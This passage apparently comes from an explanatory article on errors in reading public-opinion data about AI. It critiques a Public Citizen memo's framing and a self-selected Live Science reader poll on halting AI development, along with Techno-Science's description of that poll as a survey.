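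Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, the article that introduces the memo, describes the evidence more accurately. It says that the public distrusts AI, supports stronger regulation and does not want industry promises alone to guide how companies deploy AI. The memo contains a poll supporting each claim. A politician who read only the memo's first sentence might think that voters wanted AI stopped, but most of the memo's polls are about who should supervise AI and how strictly.

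The fourth error is to treat a reader poll as a measure of public opinion. In September 2025, Afifi-Sabet's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI* invited readers of the science news site Live Science to vote online. The headline asked about stopping AI "before it becomes a threat to our species", so a reader who voted "no" could seem to accept that the threat was coming. The article above the poll mentioned "countless benefits" but ended by asking whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers".

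When Live Science reported the results, 1,787 readers had voted. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now because the risks were too great, 30% wanted to delay it until proper safeguards existed, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Each answer, as Live Science describes it, combined a policy with a reason. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because readers had to visit the site, open an article about AI destroying humanity and care enough to vote. They may resemble the general public, but there is no reason to assume they do.

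Live Science introduced the figures by saying that "public opinion is sharply divided", though it described the voters as readers throughout. Techno-Science's *Will AI surpass us?* called the vote a survey and concluded that the figures "show a deep division in public opinion". This is an odd description even of the readers who voted, since 76% of them wanted AI stopped or delayed. Because the voters were volunteers, nobody can calculate a margin of error, and more votes from the same kind of reader would not make the result more representative.
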